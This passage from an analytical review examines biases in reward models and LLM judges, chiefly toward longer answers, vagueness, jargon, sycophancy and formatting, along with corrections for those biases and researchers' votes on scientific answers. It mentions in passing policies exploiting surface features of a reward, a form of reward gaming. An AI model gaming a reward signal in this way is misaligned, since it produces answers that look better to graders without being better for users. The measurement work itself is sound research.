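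They then measured how strongly each feature predicted choices on the controlled pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices than of people's, but the difference in sign is more important. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of a feature, while the model was more likely to choose it. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the training data caused the preferences. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence of this with an experiment in which they added biased pairs to the training data and retrained.

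The repair uses the same rewriting technique. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained the reward models further on them. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. The results differ greatly by feature:

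| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

After the repair, the reward models' agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The models chose longer answers less often, but there is no firm evidence that they became better at predicting which longer answers people prefer. Such a gain would be hard to detect because the human labels on length are noisy.

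The synthetic pairs always put the feature in the rejected answer, so they can train a reward model to score lists lower, but not to distinguish useful lists from unhelpful ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the higher miscalibration for structure and sycophancy as overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. The intervals for both features include zero.

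### When length deserves credit

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate useful detail from padding. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer *z* to an instruction *x* has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

*D* is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. It is measured by conditional entropy, which indicates how unpredictable the answer is once the instruction is known.

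One test of the idea had GPT-4 write answers under different instructions and compare them with its ordinary answers, which have a win rate of 50% by definition. Repeating the ordinary answer three times added length but no information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also scored below 50%, although their entropy was similar to that of the ordinary answers. When the instructions changed only how much to cover, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones.

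These results suggest that judges don't simply count words, but give credit for length when it adds relevant information and take credit away for obvious padding. But pasting an answer three times is a very crude form of padding. The more fluent padding in the pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues still misled LLM judges.

The formula is also less suitable for science than for ordinary chat. Because the two parts are added, enough information can make up for a lack of correctness, so a long answer with a wrong conclusion could outrank a short correct one. Hu and colleagues show that each part affects the win rate, but they assume that the two combine by addition. Entropy also doesn't measure accuracy, since a false statement can be just as unpredictable as a true one. For scientific answers, it would make more sense to credit additional information only after it passes a check for accuracy and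 relevance.

In the same paper, Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to write a richly detailed, relevant and logical response, and its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 50% to 70%. They interpret the rise as better quality, but it could equally be partly a length bias, because GPT-4 was also the judge.

The AdapAlpaca test compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. In experiments, preference training improved models less on this test than on ordinary AlpacaEval, so some of the apparent gain came with longer answers. The test can show which model makes better use of a given number of words, but not whether a model chose the right length for the question.

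### Low scores and changed verdicts

An average can hide another form of length bias. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected answers from seven language models to questions from three datasets. People rated 2,079 of the answers for correctness and informativeness, with instructions to treat excessive redundancy as a fault. The researchers then sorted the answers by length into five equal-sized groups and compared the human ratings with those of LLM judges.

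On two of the datasets, Claude 3.5 gave longer answers higher scores. The average scores from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 stayed fairly stable, but their lowest scores rose with length, so these judges seldom gave a long answer a low score. The human ratings did not show this pattern. On the third dataset, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, human scores also rose with length, but less steeply than the LLM judges' scores.

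The long and short answers differed in ways other than length, so this was not a controlled experiment. The human ratings help, because people rated answers from the same collection and gave some of the long ones low marks. The finding matters most for long answers that are wrong, which a grader should score low. The paper is inconsistent about the result. According to its introduction, LLM judges show no significant length bias, but according to its results and conclusion, they favour longer answers. The detailed results support the conclusion.

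Xian and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tended to favour answers with rarer words when it scored them against detailed criteria. Human ratings showed no clear link with word rarity on two of the three datasets. This possible preference resembles the reward models' preference for jargon, although rare words are sometimes the correct technical terms.

Other tests add a potentially biasing feature to an answer and count how often the judge's verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses two measures. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change, and the consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the judge repeats an unchanged comparison. The consistency rate is needed to separate the effect of the bias from randomness. If a judge keeps 85% of its verdicts after the change but only 95% when nothing has changed, about 5 of the 15 percentage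 points lost could be due to randomness.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) extends this kind of testing to 12 biases in a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. It reports each judge's bias susceptibility rate alongside its accuracy on the unaltered answers, so that readers can tell a biased judge from a weak one. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a recent reward model, judged 83% of the unaltered comparisons correctly but remained highly susceptible to several biases, as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

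### A small length effect in expert-level answers

The same Skywork model appears much less biased in another analysis. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) used it to select training data for difficult prompts in fields such as biology, medicine and engineering. GPT-4o wrote five candidate answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. Across 5,000 prompts, the chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, and the reward model chose the longest candidate for 30.8% of the prompts. Yin and colleagues conclude that length was not the dominant factor.

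That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a bias. Random choice would select the longest candidate 20% of the time, and the reward model selected it about one and a half times as often. Over 5,000 prompts, that gap is far too large to be chance. We don't know whether it comes from a bias toward length or from better content in the longer answers, because nobody measured the candidates' quality independently. The invented reward model at the start of this section ignored length and still had a correlation of 0.45.

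A length bias would also have been hard to detect in this setting, because one model wrote all five candidates from the same prompt and they were probably similar in length and style. RM-Bench, by contrast, compares chat answers of 40 tokens with answers of more than 400. The 0.31 also seems to pool the answers to all prompts, which would make it hard to interpret because scores from different prompts are not directly comparable. The share of prompts on which the longest candidate won avoids this problem.

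The PiKa figures provide even less information about format. The two sample answers in the paper contain many headings, numbered points and bullet lists. If the other candidates looked similar, a reward model with a strong preference for lists would have had few plain answers to reject.

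## When reward models favour short answers

Most of the reward models described so far favour longer answers, but SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct favoured shorter ones in RM-Bench. A brevity bias could harm teaching, where a worked solution is longer than a bare result. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias in school mathematics and found signs of it in several leading reward models.

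### One correct solution at two lengths

The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of word problems in grade-school mathematics. Mathematics suits the test because a writer can lengthen a solution without changing whether it is correct. Fein and colleagues built a set of three solutions for each problem:

1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, attempted the problem 100 times.
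2. The researchers checked the attempts and drew one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct ones average 171 words and the incorrect ones 184.
3. The same model rewrote the correct solution to be "much more verbose", with more explanation and context but the same answer. The rewrites average 477 words.

In an invented problem, Maya buys 3 packs of 12 pencils and gives away 10. The concise solution multiplies 3 by 12, subtracts 10 and gives 26. The wrong one adds 3 and 12, subtracts 10 and gives 5. The verbose one also gives 26, but first explains what a pack is, why multiplication is the right operation and how to check the subtraction.

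Fein and colleagues then counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one. They allow a reward model to prefer one length to another, but extra words should not make it choose a wrong answer, so the two rates should be equal.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each of five reward models scored the correct solution higher. The oldest model is from OpenAssistant and is built on a language model called DeBERTa. Three of the four newer models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training pipeline, but start from different language models. The fourth comes from AllenAI.

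| Reward model | Concise correct vs wrong | Verbose correct vs wrong | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

When the solutions were of similar length, DeBERTa was right about half the time, which is no better than chance. Its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions therefore reflects their length or style rather than an ability to judge the mathematics.

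The newer models moved in the other direction and penalised long-winded solutions. All four still chose the verbose correct solution more often than the wrong one, but they chose the wrong one in 29% to 44% of pairs. Fein and colleagues describe the models as preferring concise but incorrect answers to correct ones, which overstates the result. The wrong solutions were slightly longer on average than the concise correct ones, so the test doesn't show that the models favour short answers.

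The penalty still changed many outcomes. AllenAI's model ranked the correct solution above the wrong one for 81.2% of the questions when the correct solution was concise, but for only 56.2% when it was verbose. So for at least a quarter of the questions, the wrong solution scored below the concise correct solution but above the verbose one.

### Length or something else in the rewrites

The verbose solutions may be worse as well as longer. A small model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote them and could easily have introduced a mistake or a confusing detour when it had to triple the length of a simple calculation. Fein and colleagues describe checking the original solutions but not the rewrites.

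Faulty rewrites probably don't explain the whole effect, because all the reward models scored the same solutions. Suppose a faulty rewrite makes a reward model choose at random between two bad solutions. About 80% of the rewrites would then have to be faulty to produce the drop in AllenAI's model (25.0 / 31.2), but only about 30% to produce the drop in Skywork-Llama (7.5 / 25.2). One set of rewrites can't have both error rates. AllenAI's model was only slightly better than Skywork-Llama at spotting wrong solutions of ordinary length, so its larger drop is less likely to come from being better at spotting faults in long text.

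The experiment also lacks a verbose wrong solution, so it is hard to tell whether the reward models penalise length or are worse at recognising correct mathematics in long solutions. If 300 extra words only make a correct solution harder to recognise, accuracy will fall towards 50% but not below it, as it did for all four newer models. Comparing verbose correct solutions with verbose wrong ones would separate the two explanations. A length penalty would cancel out because it would apply to both solutions, whereas difficulty recognising correct solutions would still lower accuracy.

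A correction that Fein and colleagues tried gives some indirect evidence that reward models penalise verbosity. They removed from each network's internal state the component that distinguishes verbose from concise solutions. Accuracy on verbose solutions then rose by 8 to 19 points in three of the newer models, while accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than a point. This is easier to explain if the models had been penalising verbosity. Skywork-Llama gained only 2 points, too few to rule out chance, so the evidence is weakest for that model.

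Even if the penalty is real, length itself may not be the cause. The rewrites also differ from the originals in tone and in how directly they reach the answer, and reward models can react strongly to such features. In another test by Fein and colleagues, opening with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the newer reward models' chance of scoring a correct answer above a wrong one by 23 to 31 points. That test averaged results over four sets of questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with those above, but a few words of hedging seem to reduce most of these models' accuracy at least as much as 300 words of explanation do.

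### The same reward models on ordinary answers

The penalty largely disappears when nobody has deliberately lengthened the answers. Fein and colleagues measured how scores vary with length in three other collections. One was RewardBench 2, a general test for reward models with questions on safety, reasoning and chat. They built the other two by gathering 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and to each of 807 GSM8K questions.

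| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all answers pooled | AlpacaEval, within each prompt | GSM8K, within each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |

On RewardBench 2, scores rise with length for every model, including the four that marked down verbose mathematics. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, and the better answers may simply be longer. The AlpacaEval column is more informative because it compares answers to the same prompt. Skywork-Llama still shows a modest positive correlation there. That fits PiKa, where the same reward model selected slightly longer answers to expert-level prompts. AllenAI's model, which had the largest drop in the triplet test, is the only one with a negative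 correlation.

On ordinary GSM8K solutions, small differences in length, such as those between a model's repeated answers to the same question, hardly affect the newer reward models' scores. But these models penalise solutions that are nearly three times as long as necessary. Neither "favours length" nor "favours brevity" therefore describes them well. Skywork-Llama, for example, can score longer chat answers somewhat higher and still penalise padded arithmetic.

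Other graders reward length in mathematics. *CoLD* (2025) associates redundant phrasing and wordy transitions with undeservedly high scores from process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4, acting as a stand-in for a reward model, preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones, the opposite of the GSM8K result.

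Few experiments test directly for brevity bias. The triplet test covers arithmetic problems with a single numerical answer, and there appears to be no equivalent for explanations in biology or history. Such a test would be harder to build because longer explanations usually contain more facts.

### Where the penalty may come from

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to data curation that went too far in removing a preference for verbose answers. They cite the papers that introduced the Skywork and AllenAI models as evidence that the developers selected training data for this purpose. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because nobody trained the same reward model with and without the curation. DeBERTa is a poor control because it differs from the newer models in age, architecture and ability as well as in training data.

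The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, yet their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 13.9 points, so the underlying language model affects the size of the penalty. Training also matters, because Skywork-Llama and AllenAI's model both start from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, yet the accuracy of AllenAI's model fell more than three times as far. That difference could come from curation or anything else the two developers did differently.

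A reward model could also learn to penalise padding without any curation. When Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people controlled pairs of answers, they chose the longer version only about a third of the time. A reward model that learned this preference from honest labels would mark down a 477-word solution to a pencil problem. Its error would be giving padding too much weight relative to correctness.

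Another possibility is that reward models favour length only up to a point. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained an ordinary reward model on chat conversations, with no correction for length, and fitted a curve to its scores. The scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. The verbose GSM8K solutions are much longer than that. The curve is weak evidence, since it pools different prompts and doesn't hold quality fixed, but it suggests that the same reward model can favour length among short answers and not among long ones.

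### Corrections that lower accuracy

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) ran a more closely controlled experiment in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They trained several reward models from the same language model, Vicuna-7B, on WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open questions. They trained one reward model in the ordinary way. For another, they balanced the data so that, at each size of length gap, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. For a third, they used ODIN, an existing method that learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score.

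| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Failures when people chose the longer answer | Failures when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced lengths | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |

A failure is a pair in which the reward model scored the rejected answer higher. Both corrections turned the strong positive correlation between score and length slightly negative. They also more than doubled the failures on pairs in which people had chosen the longer answer. Because the base model and the source of the data stayed the same, the corrections must have caused the change. That makes the curation account of the GSM8K result more believable, although the reversal is small and didn't appear every time. When Bu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, balancing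 left a weak positive correlation of 0.12.

Bu and colleagues conclude that the corrections suppress a legitimate preference. They argue that some questions call for a long answer and that a reward model should take this into account. In their own method, how much length counts depends on the prompt. The method reached 63.2% accuracy and failed on 30.5% of the pairs in which people chose the longer answer.

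Bu and colleagues label a pair of answers "length-sensitive" if the longer one won, but it may have won because it was more accurate, so the label doesn't show that people wanted length. They label the other pairs "length-neutral". Their example is a question about what makes garlic and other foods without pepper taste hot, but one vote for a shorter answer is weak evidence that the question doesn't need a longer one.

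Zhao and colleagues interpret this kind of result in the opposite way. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would be right on every pair where people chose the longer one, whatever the answers said, so accuracy on those pairs should fall once a correction removes that shortcut. In their test set, people chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so the shortcut also raises overall accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues corrected a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 69.1% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and rose from 47.6% to 66.4% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 66.4% to 67.3%.

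Their argument explains much of the loss in the WebGPT experiment. If pairs with a longer winner and pairs with a shorter winner counted equally, the ordinary reward model would be right 58.2% of the time, the balanced one 59.2% and ODIN 57.9%. The balanced model's loss disappears, and ODIN's shrinks to 0.3 percentage points. The remaining disagreement is about whether the longer answers deserved to win. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often favour detail for good reason, for example when an open question calls for supporting evidence.

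Results on technical questions give some support to Bu and colleagues' interpretation. They also tested their WebGPT reward models on two unfamiliar datasets. On chat conversations, the length corrections lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 54.2% with balanced lengths and to 54.4% with ODIN. Of these materials, technical explanations are the most similar to scientific answers, and length may be a better guide to their content than it is in chat. But Bu and colleagues don't report which answers were longer in the pairs that the reward models misjudged, so accuracy could also have fallen because the models could no longer use length as a shortcut.

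Accuracy tables like these may be unable to settle the question. Lamparth and colleagues define overcorrection as a correction that makes the policy trained on it write worse answers than before, without the policy having shifted to exploiting some other surface feature. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish overcorrection from a successful correction, even if the true quality of every answer is known, because training leads the policy to write answers unlike those in the test set, and the corrected reward may behave differently on them. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out overcorrection.

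Bu and colleagues trained policies with their reward models. The ordinary reward model made answers 32% longer than before reinforcement learning, and ODIN made them 4% longer. Balancing made them 37% shorter, as would be expected from a brevity bias. GPT-4o then compared the other two policies' answers with those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The balanced policy lost 45% of its comparisons and won 25%, while ODIN's lost 31% and won 28%. Some of the balanced policy's losses may reflect a bias towards longer answers in GPT-4o, because the balanced policy's answers were less than half as long as the ordinary policy's.

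## What researchers and automated judges prefer in scientific answers

Most of the human preferences described so far came from crowd workers or visitors to chat sites, few of whom could check a scientific answer. Two datasets contain researchers' votes on answers to questions about the scientific literature. These votes can be compared with the preferences of ordinary users and automated judges, although the two datasets give conflicting results on length.

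### How SciArena collects votes

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a public site that works much like Chatbot Arena. A researcher types a question, such as what makes large RNA molecules hard to characterise for drug development. A retrieval system searches a large index of papers and passes the 30 most relevant extracts to two randomly chosen language models. Each model writes an answer with citations, and the researcher votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad".

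The first phase involved 102 researchers, all graduate or doctoral students with at least two peer-reviewed publications. Of these, 42 were in engineering, 28 in the natural sciences, 16 in healthcare, and 16 in the humanities and social sciences. Each received an hour of training. The dataset now has 20,832 votes, and voters chose a winner in 89% of them.

The votes are fairly reliable. When a second expert from a similar field judged 400 of the pairs, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. Researchers who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later gave the same verdict 94% of the time.

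Because both models work from the same extracts, neither can win by finding better papers. Zhao and colleagues also tell the models to write plain text, and another language model removes any remaining Markdown before the vote. The votes therefore can't show whether researchers like bullet points, headings or bold type. Some structure still remains in the wording. In one printed example, OpenAI's o3 numbers four technical problems from (i) to (iv) within a paragraph, and the accompanying analysis praises the answer for its clarity.

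### Length and citations in the votes

Zhao and colleagues added length and citations to a Bradley-Terry regression to measure their effect, as LMSYS had done for style. They compared the results with those for Chatbot Arena and Search Arena, a section of the same site for models that search the web. The paper *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses 12,652 votes that users cast in that section over seven weeks in 2025.

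| Feature | Chatbot Arena | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | – | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | – | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | – | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
| Citations that contradict the claim | – | No clear effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |

If two models are equally strong, an answer one unit longer would win about 53.5% of votes in SciArena, 56% in Chatbot Arena and 58% in Search Arena. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SciArena has less length bias and more reliable votes.

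The two coefficients are not directly comparable because the number of words in one unit of length depends on how much answer lengths vary within each dataset. Two SciArena models that answer from the same extracts may write answers of similar length, so one unit there could represent fewer extra words than in Chatbot Arena. If it represented half as many, the two coefficients would imply roughly the same preference for length.

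The preference for length varies with the question. For simple factual lookups in Search Arena, the length coefficient falls to 0.156, less than half its overall value. Four researchers who compared SciArena with commercial tools sometimes found more useful information in the long reports of "deep research" systems when exploring a topic, but one complained that such systems over-explain when a reader needs only two or three key papers.

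The two sites differ more clearly in their citation results. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to pair each claim with its citation and check whether the cited web page supported the claim. In about 800 conversations, users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Some of the irrelevant citations pointed to loosely related sources, and others accompanied claims that differed subtly from the source.

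Length may explain part of this result, since longer answers make more claims and so tend to have more citations of both kinds. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. But length can't easily explain the SciArena result, which comes from 3,000 votes, with citations labelled by o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Longer answers did slightly better there too, but answers with more irrelevant or contradicting citations did worse. The researchers who voted seem to have noticed whether a citation fitted the claim, or at least to have preferred more carefully written answers.

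Experts may still be impressed by a long list of references. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes ScienceArena, a separate site with a similar name, which invites doctoral students and faculty members to compare AI research tools. In its literature reviews, answers with more citations consistently did better, even when they discussed each source only briefly, and they often beat answers that examined fewer sources in depth. The paper calls this a visual bias but gives no coefficients or vote counts.

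ScienceArena's voters may have had a good reason to prefer literature reviews with more references. If the tools searched for papers themselves, a review with only five references may have missed most of the relevant work. In SciArena, both models choose from the same extracts, so a high citation count is weaker evidence of a thorough search. ScienceArena's voters also did not favor length in every task, since they preferred short, focused assessments to exhaustive ones when the task was to review a paper.

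### Separating length from content

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in which both answers had citations and the vote named a winner. They used a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that estimates an overall effect while allowing for differences between groups:

$$\log \frac{P(y = 1 \mid u)}{1 - P(y = 1 \mid u)} = X\beta + Zu$$

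Here *y* is 1 if the researcher chose answer A. *X* contains the differences between the two answers, such as how much longer A is, and β contains the effects shared by all comparisons. The term *Zu* adjusts for differences between groups because, for example, some language models are stronger than others and length may matter more in one subject than in another. The regression treats these adjustments as random draws centred on zero, so it makes only a small adjustment for a group with few votes unless the evidence is strong.

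As a check, Hou and colleagues ranked the 23 language models by estimated strength. Their ranking correlated at 0.92 with SciArena's own.

The regression compares the two answers on five features:

- **Length** is the number of characters.
- **Unique content** is the share of an answer's content that the other answer doesn't cover, according to an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.
- **Citation count** is the total number of citations.
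- **Citation diversity** is higher when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources.
- **Citation age** is based on the publication years of the sources.

Diversity is measured by entropy:

$$D = -\left(p_1 \log_2 p_1 + p_2 \log_2 p_2 + \dots + p_n \log_2 p_n\right)$$

Each *p* is the share of the answer's citations that go to one source, and the sum covers all *n* sources that the answer cites. An answer that cites eight papers once each has a diversity of 3. An answer that cites four papers equally often has a diversity of 2, whether it cites each paper twice (eight citations) or three times (12 citations).

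The researchers preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in citation count lowered it by 3.5 points. All else being equal, they would tend to prefer the first answer in the example to the second, and the second to the third. Unique content added 4.2 points. Neither length nor the age of the sources had a significant effect. The estimate for length was −1.2 points (95% interval −3.4 to +1.0).

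These results seem to contradict SciArena's own coefficients, which are positive for both length and citation count. Chance probably doesn't explain the disagreement about length, because a coefficient of 0.141 corresponds to a gain of about 3.5 points, well above the top of that interval.

The most likely reason is that the two analyses control for different things. A longer answer usually contains more material that the other answer lacks. SciArena's analysis has no separate measure of content, so its length coefficient includes the effect of this material. Hou and colleagues measure unique content separately, so their length estimate covers only the remaining effect of using more characters. The two citation estimates differ for a similar reason. An additional citation often adds a new source, which researchers like, but it may instead repeat an old one, which they seem to dislike. The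 two effects could largely cancel out in SciArena's single coefficient of 0.039.

Hou and colleagues also left out ties and used data from 23 language models, whereas SciArena had 47 by January 2026. They allowed a model's strength to vary with the discipline and the type of question. These choices could also account for some of the difference.

The reanalysis therefore suggests that researchers give no extra credit for length when two answers are equally distinctive in content, not that they are indifferent to long answers. Zhao and colleagues found clear signs that researchers value detail. Zhao's team examined 200 votes on o3 and other leading models and listed fuller discussion of the cited papers and broader coverage among o3's strengths. Lack of detail was a common fault in the answers that researchers rejected.

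### A second dataset with a strong preference for length

Hou and colleagues ran a similar analysis on ResearchQA and found that length had by far the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 13.9 to 29.0. Unique content had no clear effect.

The votes come from *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from survey articles in 75 research fields. Only eight fields had human annotators. Of the 31 annotators, 21 worked on language processing or computer vision, while only two worked in physics and one in genetics. They compared answers that GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote using papers retrieved for each question.

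The ResearchQA result for length is much less secure than the one from SciArena. Hou and colleagues had only 169 usable pairs, all comparing the same two language models. Their regression has no term for which model wrote an answer, so if one model tended to write longer and more accurate answers, the length estimate would include some of its advantage in accuracy. The SciArena analysis covers 23 models, which makes it possible to separate a model's strength from the typical length of its answers.

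The voting procedure may also have made annotators more inclined to choose longer answers. The same annotators scored each answer on how fully it covered a list of expected points, and a longer answer has room for more of them. After checking two answers against such a list, they may well have chosen the more complete one. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in annotators, procedures and answers explain the conflict with SciArena, but they leave the question open.

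The citation findings are more consistent. ResearchQA's annotators also preferred diverse citations (+11.7 points) and fewer citations overall (−6.5 points), although the second result is only just significant. They penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points.

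### Four automated judges

Hou and colleagues also gave the pairs to four LLM judges. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B are general language models, and Skywork-Critic 70B is a generative reward model. The researchers instructed the judges to assess relevance, accuracy, clarity and the appropriate use of citations. Each judge evaluated every pair twice, once with the answers in each order.

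The table gives the effect of each feature on the SciArena verdicts, in percentage points per standard deviation. Values in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Who chose | Length | Unique content | Citation diversity | Citation count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | (−1.2) | +4.2 | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama | +10.1 | +11.3 | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma | +11.1 | +13.5 | +5.2 | (+1.4) |
| Qwen | +9.4 | +18.0 | +6.2 | (−0.4) |
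| Skywork-Critic | (0.0) | +9.2 | +7.0 | −12.8 |

The three general models favoured longer answers even when unique content was the same. Some gap between the researchers and the automated judges is expected because the researchers vote less consistently, which shrinks all their effects. But inconsistency probably doesn't explain the whole difference in length effects. Gemma's effect for unique content is about three times the researchers'. If the researchers shared Gemma's priorities and only voted less consistently, their length effect should also be about a third of Gemma's, or 3.5 points, but it is estimated at slightly below zero.

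Skywork-Critic showed no preference for length. It was built on Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the Llama judge, so its training as a reward model may have removed the preference, but this is a guess because the test included only one reward model. Skywork-Critic may still favor some kinds of formatting. A Skywork-Critic model almost always preferred bold type in the formatting test by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, and SciArena can't detect such a preference because its answers are in plain text.

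Skywork-Critic's penalty for citation count is the largest departure from the researchers' preferences on citations. The researchers also preferred fewer citations at a given level of diversity, but Skywork-Critic's effect is more than three times as large. Part of this gap could be due to Skywork-Critic's greater consistency, since its effect for unique content is also about twice theirs. A developer who used Skywork-Critic as a reward model could train a policy to cite each source only once, even where a second citation would help a reader trace a claim. But the penalty may not be general, because Hou and colleagues found no significant effect of citation count for any judge on ResearchQA.

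The three general models had similar preferences for length in both datasets. On ResearchQA, a one-standard-deviation increase in length added 9.1 points for Llama, 11.2 for Gemma and 5.9 for Qwen. The human estimate was −1.2 on SciArena and +21.4 on ResearchQA, so the models gave length more weight than people did on SciArena and less on ResearchQA. Correcting the models to match people on one dataset would therefore make them match people less well on the other.

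Telling the judges to ignore length made little difference. Hou and colleagues added the sentence "Do NOT allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation" and repeated the SciArena test. Between 97% and 99% of the verdicts stayed the same, so the longer answers' share of wins could have fallen by at most about three percentage points. Asking the judges to reason step by step changed more verdicts, between 5% and 16%. The small effect of the length instruction gives little reason to rely on the similar warning in MT-Bench's standard instructions.

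The judges also differed from people on faulty references. ResearchQA's annotators marked down mismatched citations, but none of the judges significantly penalised them. The comparison is slightly unfair because the annotators could open the cited sources and the judges couldn't, although a missing entry in a reference list is visible without opening any sources.

Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair, leaving the rest unchanged. Replacing the publication years with future or incorrect past years, or shuffling the words in each title, reduced how often each of the four judges chose that answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping web addresses between references, which breaks the links but leaves the list looking normal, changed this rate by only 2 to 4 points.

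The reference list affects the judges' scores, but it isn't clear that the judges assess whether the references are valid. Incorrect past years lowered an answer's score more than future years did, although a future publication date is plainly impossible and a wrong past date is hard to spot without looking it up.

### How often judges match the researchers

Zhao and colleagues built SciArena-Eval to test judges on 2,000 of the votes, with 500 from each of the four broad disciplines and no ties. A judge sees the question and both answers and has to pick the one the researcher chose, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

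| Judge | Developer | Matches the researcher's vote |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 65.1% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 64.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | OpenAI | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 61.2% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | OpenAI | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI | 60.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 59.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 57.5% |

With 2,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the top few judges is uncertain. All of these models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

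The best automated judge scores far below the 82% agreement between experts, and a judge could score even higher than 82%. If each expert independently picked the better answer 90% of the time, two experts would agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a judge that always picked the better answer would agree with each expert 90% of the time.

The experts may have agreed on more than 82% of the pairs with a clear winner. Zhao and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.76, which corrects agreement for chance. With only two equally common verdicts, 82% agreement would give a kappa of 0.64, so the experts were probably choosing among all four verdicts. These include ties and "both bad", which make agreement harder.

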